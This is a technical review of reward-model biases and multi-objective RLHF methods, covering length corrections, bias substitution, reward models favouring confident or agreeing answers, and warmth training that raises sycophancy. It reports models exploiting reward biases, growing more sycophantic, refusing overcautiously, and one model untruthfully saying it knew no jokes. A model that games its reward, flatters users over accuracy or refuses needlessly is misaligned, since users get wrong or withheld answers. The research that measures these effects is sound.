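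With $\alpha=0.33$, the strength used for maths, a response with a reward of 0.9 and 1.5 times the average length has a rescaled reward of 0.60. One with a reward of 0.3 and half the average length has 0.26, so the better response still scores much higher. But with the same lengths and original rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the rescaled rewards are 0.40 and 0.43, so the shorter, slightly worse response scores higher. Training with GR3 can therefore still sacrifice some quality for brevity.

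Li and colleagues limit this loss by choosing $\alpha$ in a short trial at the start of training. They take the largest value that almost never pushes an average-length response with the group's highest reward below the group's average reward. For chat, this gave an $\alpha$ of 0.00133, so a response of twice the average length loses only about 0.13% of its reward relative to an average-length one. Such a small correction probably works because GRPO divides reward differences by their standard deviation within the group. The chat rewards also have a ceiling of 1, and once most responses are close to it, a tiny difference due to length can determine which ones GRPO reinforces. Consistent with this, responses in the chat runs first got longer and then shorter.

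The table compares Qwen3-8B before training, after ordinary GRPO and after GR3, with average response lengths in tokens.

| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard score | Length | AlpacaEval win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary training doubled response length, whereas GR3 left it almost unchanged and achieved slightly higher scores. The Arena-Hard scores aren't corrected for length, but longer answers can't explain GR3's rise from 77.2 to 92.8, because the average length grew by only seven tokens. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary training lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR3 raised it to 44.1. GR3 therefore prevented leakage into length in these runs.

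### How removing one bias can strengthen another

The main objection to such corrections is bias substitution, in which removing one bias from a reward makes the trained policy exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues analyse it with a projection that takes a single feature out of the reward. They list measurable features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, such as length, stated confidence and agreement with the user, and fit a linear regression that predicts the reward $\tilde R$ from all of them on a test dataset. The projection subtracts the term for feature $i$:

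$$M_i(\tilde R)=\tilde R-g_i\,\phi_i$$

The coefficient $g_i$ measures how much the reward depends on feature $i$ when the other features stay fixed. If the developer checks the correction by repeating the regression on the same data, the subtraction guarantees that the coefficient for length is zero and the others are unchanged.

The covariance law shows how it can still affect other attributes. Subtracting $gL$ from the reward changes the effect of a small training step on an attribute $a$ by

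$$-\eta\,g\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,L)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose longer answers sound less confident because caveats take up space, with a covariance of −0.3, and $g$ is 0.5. Removing the length term then makes confidence rise by $0.15\eta$ more than it would have with the original reward. The reward's own preference for confidence hasn't changed. Its preference for length had been holding confidence down, and the correction removed that counterweight. In effect, correcting the reward for length steers the model towards shorter responses, and this can leak into any attribute correlated with length.

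The zero correlation may not last through training either. Suppose length $L$ adds $0.5L+0.2L^2$ to the reward and is normally distributed on the test data with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $L$ and $L^2$ are uncorrelated, so the projection removes $0.5L$ and leaves $0.2L^2$. If the policy's responses are on average one standard deviation longer than the test responses, the remaining term's covariance with length is $0.2\times2=0.4$. Longer responses again score higher, and the covariance is close to the 0.5 measured on the test data before the correction. If the policy's responses are on average one standard deviation shorter, the covariance is −0.4 and training shortens them further.

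### Possible outcomes and two theorems

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes of a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They call a feature spurious if actual quality doesn't depend on it once the other features are fixed. The correction succeeds if quality rises and no spurious feature other than the target changes. If quality rises but another spurious feature changes too, the result is a contaminated success. If another spurious feature changes and quality doesn't rise, the result is bias substitution. If quality falls and no other spurious feature changes, the developer has overcorrected. If nothing changes, the correction had no practical effect. The outcome can depend on which dataset the developer used to calculate the correction.

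Their first theorem is that no score calculated from a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the actual quality of every response. The proof uses a reward that adds up three features, such as length, confidence and quality, and the user cares only about quality. The features are independent in the test data, so the projection removes length and leaves the other two.

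The proof then uses four reference policies as starting points for training. Each produces normally distributed features with variance 1, but the correlations between the features differ. Removing length from the reward changes average confidence by $-\rho_{LC}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\rho_{LQ}/\beta$. Here $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and quality in the reference policy's responses, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The table gives the results for $\beta=1$.

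| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the correction and the test data are the same in all four rows, so every benchmark score is the same too.

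The theorem requires test responses whose distribution differs from that of the reference policy's responses. If the developer tests on the reference policy's responses and knows $\beta$, they can estimate the outcome using weights from the formula for the optimal policy. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

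Benchmarks can still be useful despite the theorem, since a score can predict outcomes fairly well without determining them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained policies on ten reward models with different amounts of error in their training labels. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-$N$ selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning.

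According to the second theorem, a developer can identify the outcome by measuring average quality and every spurious feature in the responses of both policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because changes in those averages define the outcomes. The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet, since the developer needs a measure of actual quality and a complete list of spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that in practice a test can only rule out substitution among the features it measures. Averages can also hide changes, such as when a model becomes overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones.

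### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the same reward model as in the GR3 chat experiments. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from each reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

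They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer to a trivia question and states how likely that answer is to be correct.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
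| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers by confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The last row shows the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. With the strongest penalty, the model was wrong more often and stated slightly higher confidence, and its confidence was a worse guide to which answers were wrong. Its tendency to abandon correct answers when a user questioned them did not change significantly.

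Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the damage. This is strong evidence of leakage from length into accuracy, because a trivia answer is only a few words long and missing detail can hardly explain the errors. However, the size of the effect is uncertain, as the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

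The evidence for substitution is weaker. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but about four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy and only one-fifth from higher confidence. The small rise in confidence meets the definition of substitution, but it doesn't show that accuracy fell because the model was exploiting the higher scores the reward model gives to confident answers. The length penalty could have damaged the model's recall of facts in some other way. Training with the length penalty but without the reward model's score would help separate these explanations. If accuracy fell just as much, the reward model's preferences could not be the cause.

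*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) found a different side effect, overcautious refusal, with another reward model. A length penalty doesn't address this problem, which remained in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained with one. Their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training.

### Biases that remain in reward models

Bias substitution can happen only if the corrected reward has other biases that a policy can exploit. Fein and colleagues looked for such biases in five reward models. Four were near the top of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, and the fifth was an older model. The reward model used in the length-penalty experiment was among the five and led the benchmark at the time. Lamparth and Fein are authors of both papers, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

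All five still had a length bias, but not always in the usual direction. The test compared an incorrect maths answer with a correct one that was either concise (about 171 words on average) or wordy (about 477). The older model favoured the wordy answers, whereas several newer ones were less likely to prefer the correct answer when it was wordy. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

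Pooled correlations can hide such an overcorrection. On RewardBench 2, the leading reward model's scores correlated positively with length (0.267), even though the model penalized wordy answers to the maths questions. Removing the verbosity direction raised this correlation to 0.305. A developer who tried to bring the correlation to zero would have lowered the scores of long answers further and probably made the problem with correct maths answers worse.

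The preference for confidence was also common. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. When the correct answer had this opening, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it admitted uncertainty. A policy could exploit this kind of preference after a length correction.

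Removing the direction associated with uncertainty reduced the bias in every model. A related correction for explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence had less consistent results. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the correct answer. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in one model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in the leading model, where the preference for high confidence had apparently been informative.

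Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues tested each reward model only on questions it got right when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred a response that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. Reducing this preference with a single direction also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. The researchers also found preferences for answers in certain positions in a list, and weak preferences for text typical of particular language models.

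*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) tested the same leading reward model by rewriting responses without changing their length. For 10 of 17 attributes, the reward model preferred the version with the attribute, while a judge model preferred the one without it. These attributes included invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from an official. Correcting for length would not remove such preferences, although a policy may not learn every bias in its reward model.

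### Whether any method rules out substitution

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded by their definition. In five, actual quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from new tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran. One of the two is the method of Fein and colleagues, which still improved quality with four of five reward models. Another twelve reported better results from the final policy but did not track a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's responses.

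This review shows that the evidence is incomplete, not that most corrections fail. Twelve methods improved the policy by some measure, and a developer may reasonably accept an improvement with a minor side effect.

GR3 was not part of the review, but it has the same gap. Its chat experiments report two benchmark scores and response length, but not factual accuracy, stated confidence or agreement with the user. The higher scores make a large loss of overall quality unlikely. But language models grade both benchmarks, and if they also give confident answers higher scores, a model could score higher by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

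The maths experiments are more reassuring about accuracy. With GR3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B improved from 52.4 to 60.1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while its average response shrank from 13,213 to 7,923 tokens. Ordinary GRPO reached 57.1 with 11,079 tokens. However, the reward in these runs came from checking the final answer, so the model had no learned preference for confident wording to exploit, and the results can't show how GR3 behaves with a biased reward model.

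GR3 may still be safer than the penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested. Their penalty gives a wrong answer as much credit for brevity as a correct one, which is the fault GR3 was designed to avoid. They also trained a smaller model and limited responses to 256 tokens during training, compared with 4,096 in the GR3 chat runs. These differences make it hard to predict the results of one experiment from the other.

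A direct comparison would train three copies of the same model, one with ordinary GRPO, one with a fixed length penalty and one with GR3, and adjust the two length corrections until they produced equally long responses. It would then measure TriviaQA accuracy, stated confidence, refusals and agreement with the user in all three. If accuracy fell only with the fixed penalty, the form of the correction would be the likely cause. If it also fell with GR3, the shortening itself would be the more likely cause.

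## Training methods that try to keep attributes separate

A developer can train on several attributes at once, and try to stop progress on one from undoing progress on another, instead of correcting one bias at a time. Most of these methods are designed to improve every attribute being trained, not to keep off-target attributes unchanged.

### Seven ways to combine objectives

Lu and Jiang compared seven established ways of combining rewards by training three small Qwen models on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Simple rules scored each response 0 or 1 on each objective. Linear weighting adds the rewards with fixed weights, here about a third each, and dynamic weighting changes the weights during training. The Lagrangian method maximizes accuracy and puts more weight on conciseness or clarity whenever its average is below 0.9. Tchebycheff scalarization works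 on whichever objective is furthest below its best value so far. GradNorm and MGDA combine the objectives' gradients, which are the directions in parameter space that improve each objective fastest. PAMA adapts MGDA to language models but combines the rewards instead of the gradients.

With each of the seven methods, some objectives improved while others fell or did not change in at least one model. With GradNorm, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B quickly lost accuracy while its answers became shorter and clearer. Linear and dynamic weighting had the same effect on the instruction-tuned version. The Lagrangian method preserved accuracy in the base version but did not improve conciseness or clarity, and PAMA had the same result in the instruction-tuned version. A third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, could improve on all three objectives with the same methods.

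Such failures are usually explained by gradients that point in opposing directions, but Lu and Jiang found that the cosine similarities between gradients were mostly zero or positive. This is puzzling because, when gradients don't oppose each other, a small enough step along a positively weighted sum of them can't lower any objective. Noise may partly explain the failures, since each update used only 32 prompts, and real steps are not infinitely small.

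### Adjusting the weights during training

Lu and Jiang's remedy, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), applies the covariance law during training. After each update, it calculates how strongly each reward covaries with the training signal across 16 responses to the same prompt, then averages over the prompts. The training signal is the weight that the algorithm gives each response after clipping. CTWA smooths this covariance over time and compares the result, $\bar c_m$, with a target $c^*_m$. If the covariance is too low, the objective's weight $\lambda_m$ goes up:

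$$\delta_m=\max(0,\;c^*_m-\bar c_m),\qquad \lambda_m\leftarrow\lambda_m\,e^{0.05\,\delta_m}$$

The targets were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for the other two. If the covariance for accuracy is 0.05, the shortfall is 0.10 and each update multiplies the weight by $e^{0.005}$. After 100 such updates the weight has grown by 65%.

With REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm without clipping, CTWA reached the highest accuracy in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with competitive conciseness and clarity. In the two Qwen2.5 models, the Lagrangian method ended slightly more accurate than CTWA, but its responses were longer and less clear. With GRPO, three methods stayed more accurate than CTWA in the Qwen2.5 models, but two of them did much worse on the other objectives, and the third, Tchebycheff, had collapsed under REINFORCE. CTWA's advantage is therefore its balanced performance across objectives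 and algorithms.

Part of that advantage may come from the targets. Lu and Jiang describe the three objectives as equally important, but the target for accuracy is almost twice as high as the other two, and the weight on accuracy grew much faster than the other weights during training. Linear weighting did not add this emphasis, so training it with CTWA's final weights from the start would show whether the continual adjustment matters or only the extra emphasis on accuracy.

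CTWA also keeps raising an objective's weight when that objective is already perfect. If every response is clear, for example, the clarity reward never varies, so its covariance is zero, which CTWA treats as a shortfall.

### Keeping pairs on which the objectives agree

The training data can cause the conflict between attributes. In *Reward Consistency*, a study of DPO and similar methods, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a pair of responses reward-consistent if the preferred one scores higher on every objective. In 40% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, the more helpful response was no more harmless than the other, so training on these pairs for helpfulness can make a model less safe.

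A Llama 3 model was first trained for harmlessness with DPO, then for helpfulness with different selections of pairs from UltraFeedback. The harmless rate is the share of safe responses to the dangerous requests in AdvBench. For the helpfulness win rate, GPT-4o compares the trained model's responses with those of the model before either stage of training.

| Data for the helpfulness stage | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
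|---|---|---|
| None (harmlessness training only) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only inconsistent pairs | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only consistent pairs | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness data mixed | 76.5% | 63.7% |
| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Discarding the inconsistent pairs protected harmlessness but lost about four-fifths of the helpfulness gain. Xu and colleagues therefore built new pairs by generating eight more responses for each prompt, scoring all ten on both objectives, and keeping only the pairs in which one response scored higher on both. From these, they chose the pair with the largest difference in helpfulness. This recovered nearly all of the helpfulness gain and lost only 6 points of harmlessness.

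Both parts of the selection contributed. On HelpSteer2, the full method reached a harmless rate of 84.2% and a win rate of 62.9%. Removing the consistency requirement lowered the harmless rate to 70.0% and raised the win rate to 69.6%. Choosing a random consistent pair instead of the one with the largest gap raised the harmless rate slightly, to 86.7%, but lowered the win rate to 55.0%.

The method also worked with a third stage of training for truthfulness. Using new consistent pairs in both later stages gave a harmless rate of 86.3% on UltraFeedback, compared with 52.7% for the original pairs. The truthfulness scores were the same.

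These results cover only the attributes that Xu and colleagues trained on. AdvBench contains no harmless questions, so it can't be used to check whether a model has started to refuse them. The results also don't cover response length. By default, the scores were the implicit rewards of models trained with DPO, and these rewards tend to grow with the number of tokens. Choosing the pair with the largest helpfulness gap could therefore favor a long response over a short one.

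Consistent pairs also don't teach a model to change one attribute without changing the others, because the preferred response in every pair is better on all the objectives and training pushes them all up together. A developer who wants more humour at the same level of formality needs pairs that differ in humour but match in formality.

### Correcting conflicting gradients

Filtering removes conflicts from the data, but a developer may want to keep pairs on which the objectives disagree. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RACO, that resolves the conflict in the model update instead. RACO uses separate labels for each objective on the same responses and calculates a DPO gradient for each objective. It then adds a correction to the weighted sum of these gradients, towards the objectives that would otherwise do worst.

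Suppose quality improves fastest in the direction $(1, 0)$ and conciseness in the direction $(-0.5, 0.5)$, and the user gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted direction is $(0.7, 0.1)$. A small step of size $\eta$ along it changes each objective by $\eta$ times the dot product of that objective's direction and the weighted direction, so quality rises by $0.7\eta$ and conciseness falls by $0.3\eta$. The correction here points in the conciseness direction and is $c$ times as long as the weighted direction.

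| Strength of correction | Step direction | Quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0$ | $(0.7, 0.1)$ | $+0.70\eta$ | $-0.30\eta$ |
| $c=0.4$ | $(0.5, 0.3)$ | $+0.50\eta$ | $-0.10\eta$ |
| $c=0.7$ | $(0.35, 0.45)$ | $+0.35\eta$ | $+0.05\eta$ |

Chen and colleagues used 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model. The example shows that a correction does not always remove the conflict and that it makes results on the target attribute worse.

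The correction mixes the gradients of several objectives and can rely too heavily on the one the user cares about least. RACO caps each objective's coefficient in the mixture at the user's weight for that objective. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.2, so the second objective's share of the mixture falls from 70% to 40%. Chen and colleagues prove that training with this cap approaches points where ordinary training on the weighted sum could also stop. RACO can therefore improve how training reaches a compromise, but the weights still determine which points count as compromises.

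The first test used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In 60% of them, the better summary was also the longer one. Chen and colleagues compared RACO with plain weighting of the DPO losses and with the method from *AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which normally gives more weight to the attributes on which the model predicts its text most confidently. With unequal weights on Qwen3-4B, both alternatives generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense, whereas RACO improved both. However, the test measured how strongly the model favoured the winning summary in 2,000 held-out pairs, so it shows how the model ranks existing summaries, not how long its own would be.

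In other tests, which scored text that the models wrote, RACO achieved better combinations of quality and faithfulness in summaries, and generally better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails. GPT-5.1 also compared the BeaverTails responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, it preferred RACO's responses in 53% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the alternative. At equal weights the range was 47% to 71%, so RACO did not have the advantage in every comparison. As in the work on reward consistency, the main results cover only attributes that were objectives in training.

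RACO and the Qwen maths experiments address different failures. The Reddit labels often conflict, so correcting the gradients can help. In the Qwen maths experiments, Lu and Jiang found little conflict between gradients, but objectives still fell, even with MGDA, which RACO's correction builds on. Gradient correction may therefore do little to prevent that kind of interference.

### Stating every attribute in the prompt

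Conditioning a model on attribute values comes closer to separate control, because a user can request a new value for one attribute and state the current values of the others. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained a model to rate responses from 0 to 9 on seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. They then trained a language model on about 397,000 conversations with all seven predicted labels in the prompt.

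In a second round, the model generated responses for label combinations that appear in the data alongside the top quality score. The predictor then labelled these responses, and the model trained further on them with the new labels. A response that missed its requested humour level therefore became a correct example of the level it had reached.

Dong and colleagues tested control over toxicity on 100 conversation openings that people had written to provoke harmful responses. Raising the toxicity label from 0 to 9 increased the average toxicity score modestly, from 0.063 to 0.104. They tested humour on two prompts. When asked for a joke with the humour label at 6 or lower, the model replied that it didn't know any. This reply avoided humour, but it was unhelpful and presumably untrue. They didn't score the attributes that were supposed to stay the same in either test.

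Length had no label. With quality and helpfulness set to 9 and the other labels to 0, responses averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. The two models differ in many ways, so the labels may not be the cause, but the settings did not specify brevity. HelpSteer later added a verbosity label, which makes it possible to request shorter responses.

The original SteerLM puts the requested attribute values in the prompt, but Wang and colleagues point out that it does not explicitly enforce a match between those values and the model's responses. SteerLM 2.0, which they introduced with HelpSteer2, trains the model to produce matching responses. The model generates several responses to each request, and a KL loss moves it towards a distribution in which responses that fit the requested values are more likely.

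### Rare combinations

Specifying a value for every attribute also requires training examples that cover the combinations of values. Seven attributes with ten levels each allow ten million combinations, about 25 times the number of conversations that Dong and colleagues had. A model can generalize between neighbouring combinations, but correlations between attributes leave many combinations with almost no examples. If two normally distributed scores are independent, about 2.5% of responses are more than one standard deviation above average on both. With a correlation of −0.5, close to what Fu and colleagues measured between helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF, the share falls to about 0.4%.

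*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that responses in HH-RLHF cluster around average scores and that few score highly on two rewards at once. Its method first trains the model on this data with the scores in the prompt. To fill in the gaps, the model then generates 20,000 responses to prompts that request the maximum score on every reward except one, which gets a random target. Reward models score these responses, and the method discards those that fall below a threshold on every reward, such as the 70th percentile of the data. Training then continues on the remaining responses and a similar selection from the original data.

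Yang and colleagues tested trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, and between humour and helpfulness, in Llama-2-7B. The first stage alone gave good compromises, and generating extra data improved them. The method outperformed Rewarded Soups and separate reinforcement learning runs for each set of weights. These comparisons plot average scores from the same reward models that supplied the training labels, so they can't show whether length or accuracy also changed.

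The method for converting user preferences into target scores affects leakage. With two rewards, a weight of 0.5 or more sets a reward's target to the highest score in the data, a weight of 0.2 sets it 40% of the way up the range, and a weight of zero sets it to the lowest score. A user who puts all the weight on humour therefore asks for the least helpful answer, rather than one with the usual helpfulness. To keep helpfulness fixed, the developer has to bypass this conversion and enter the current answer's score directly.

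Lee and colleagues, whose prompts contain weights instead of scores, address the related problem of choosing which weights to train on. A model has to train on many different weights, and they found that the best selection depends on the attributes. Training mainly on nearly equal weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it failed to produce a good range of compromises until more extreme weights were sampled. Their method, MAESTRO, shifts sampling towards the weights for which the current policy gets the lowest combined reward. It gave the best range of compromises on most tasks, and it helped most where a fixed selection had provided too little training.

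### Steering helpfulness and verbosity together

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) introduces Directional Preference Alignment, in which a user states a preference as a vector with one entry per reward. Two people who both want helpful answers can then ask for different amounts of detail, whereas training on a single combined reward tends to suit an average user.

However, a zero for verbosity does not necessarily keep length fixed. Suppose the helpfulness score is $q+0.5L$, where $q$ is actual helpfulness and $L$ is an independent length with a variance of 1, and the verbosity score is $L$. For a preference vector $(v_1, v_2)$, the covariance of length with the combined reward is

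$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(L,\;v_1(q+0.5L)+v_2L\big)=0.5v_1+v_2$$

With the vector $(1, 0)$, responses still become longer. To keep length the same, the user has to ask for less verbosity by setting $v_2=-0.5v_1$. The right adjustment depends on the length bias of the helpfulness score, which users can't know. A developer could measure this bias and make the adjustment for them.

### Balanced and counterfactual data

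Another way to separate attributes is to remove their association from the data before training. In the earlier example, 20% of answers are funny, and 70% of the funny answers but only 30% of the others are short. A developer can weight long funny answers by about 2.1, short funny ones by about 0.54, other short answers by about 1.27 and other long ones by about 0.89. Short answers then make up 38% of both the funny answers and the others, so a model that learns this data perfectly won't shorten its answers when someone asks for humour.

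Balancing is harder when a combination is rare. If only 1% of the funny answers were long, each would have to count 62 times. The model would then learn whatever else those few answers had in common, perhaps their topic or their author's style. Generating new examples, as Yang and colleagues do, is a better option if the model can produce the rare combination. However, they aimed to add high-scoring responses, not to make the rewards independent.

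Counterfactual data consists of versions of the same response that differ in one attribute. For the question about the sky, one version might explain the scattering of light plainly, and the other give the same explanation at the same length with a joke. If the funnier version is always preferred, the pair carries information about humour but not about length or accuracy. Balancing requires a label for every attribute it balances, but a careful edit can leave the tone, facts and formatting unchanged without anyone having to measure them.

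Such edits are hard to make. *RATE* found that a language model asked to change one attribute of a text also alters its grammar and tone. If the edited versions with jokes are always more casual, training on them will teach the model to be casual as well, which is the kind of leakage the data was meant to prevent.

### Attributes missing from the list

Methods that work from a list of attributes do not account for unlisted ones, which training can also shift. CTWA adjusts only the covariances of the listed objectives, and RACO calculates its correction from the listed gradients. In the example with $c=0.7$, suppose an unlisted attribute such as warmth improves in the direction $(0, -0.5)$. The original weighted step would have lowered warmth by $0.05\eta$, and the corrected step lowers it by $0.225\eta$. Protecting conciseness makes the loss of warmth 4.5 times as large, much as removing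 one bias from a reward can strengthen another.

Choosing pairs on which the objectives agree can also increase leakage. The earlier warmth and accuracy scores were $q_1+0.5L$ and $q_2+0.5L$, where the qualities and length are independent and normally distributed. In a random pair, the response with the higher warmth score is on average 0.50 standard deviations longer than the other. When the same response wins on both scores, it is on average 0.89 standard deviations longer. Length is the only thing the two scores share, so requiring agreement favours pairs with a large difference in length. A model trained on the selected pairs would therefore learn to write longer answers than one trained on unselected pairs, even though the two scores never conflict in the selected data.

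Adding responses to the list helps only up to a point. Ten responses form 45 pairs, of which about 22 will be consistent with two independent objectives and about 11 with three. Xu and colleagues found a consistent pair for every prompt with two objectives and for all but 30 prompts with three. With ten independent objectives, the expected number of consistent pairs is 0.09, so more than nine out of ten prompts would have none. A looser, more practical rule would require the preferred response to win on the target attribute but only to stay within a small margin on the others, which is also closer to what keeping an attribute fixed means.

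*Steerable by Design* (2026) takes the conditioning signal from the reply itself during training, so it does not need a fixed list of attributes. To steer the finished model, the developer computes a signal from examples or a description of the desired concept. This signal could include attributes that nobody has named, but the method has no built-in way to identify which attributes should stay unchanged. If all the examples of humour are short, the signal may also encode brevity.

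## How warmth and humour change accuracy and safety

Examples of a style can also teach a model the behaviour that goes with it. In human writing, a warm tone often goes with comforting a friend and letting a mistake pass. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, hypothesized that a model fine-tuned to sound warmer would therefore also become more accommodating and less accurate, especially when the right answer contradicts the user. The same reasoning applies to humour, because many jokes get their surprise from a stereotype or an insult.

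### How a style can bring content with it

Suppose a model has learned from two kinds of writer, friends and examiners, and 20% of its replies resemble a friend's. Friends write warmly 80% of the time and correct 60% of mistakes. Examiners write warmly 10% of the time and correct 90% of mistakes. Within each group, tone has nothing to do with whether the writer corrects a mistake. Overall, the model corrects 84% of mistakes.

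Fine-tuning then makes every reply warm. If the model does this by drawing on whichever writers produce warm text, Bayes' rule gives the new share of friend-like replies:

$$p(\text{friend}\mid\text{warm})=\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.1}=\frac{2}{3}$$

The model now corrects 70% of mistakes (two-thirds of 60% plus one-third of 90%), 14 percentage points fewer than before. This drop can happen even if every fine-tuning example is accurate, because the association comes from text the model learned earlier. The model could instead learn to keep an examiner's content and change only the tone, which would leave accuracy unchanged. Accuracy could also fall simply because the fine-tuning examples contain errors.

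### Five models trained on warmer rewrites

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in a warmer style, with more empathy, validation and casual language. They instructed it to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, for two passes through the rewrites. Human raters found the trained models warmer, and the models also scored higher on a metric that compares how likely a text is after openings such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said".

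The test questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative) and a collection of conspiracy theories. The models answered in their own words and GPT-4o graded the answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for the task and the model. The increase was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

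The paper's abstract, however, gives a range of 10 to 30 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), lists each model's drop in accuracy under 18 conditions. The table shows the drops for three of these conditions, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief |
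|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

About a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition show a drop of at least 10 points, and most of these come from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. The largest drop is 27.5 points. These figures combine the four tasks, so the drop on a single task can be larger. The range in the abstract describes the worse cases, while 7.43 is the average for plain questions. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) call the warm models "up to 30% less accurate", which at least presents the figure as a maximum. Sadness made the drop larger in three models but smaller in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

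If warmth makes models accommodating, it should reduce accuracy more when the user is wrong. Across all the contexts, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.6 points when the user stated no belief and by 11.0 points when the user stated a false one, which fits that prediction. But more than two-thirds of the increase remains when there is no stated belief to agree with, so agreement with the user can't be the whole explanation. Warm answers might also be vaguer or leave out the detail that makes an answer correct.

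### General damage, length and a cold style

Fine-tuning can cause general damage to a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tested broad knowledge, mathematics and refusals. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused the harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as the originals did. Across models, the loss of accuracy didn't track general damage. Llama-8B had the clearest general damage but lost almost no accuracy on plain questions, while Mistral-Small lost 15 points on plain questions and none on MMLU.

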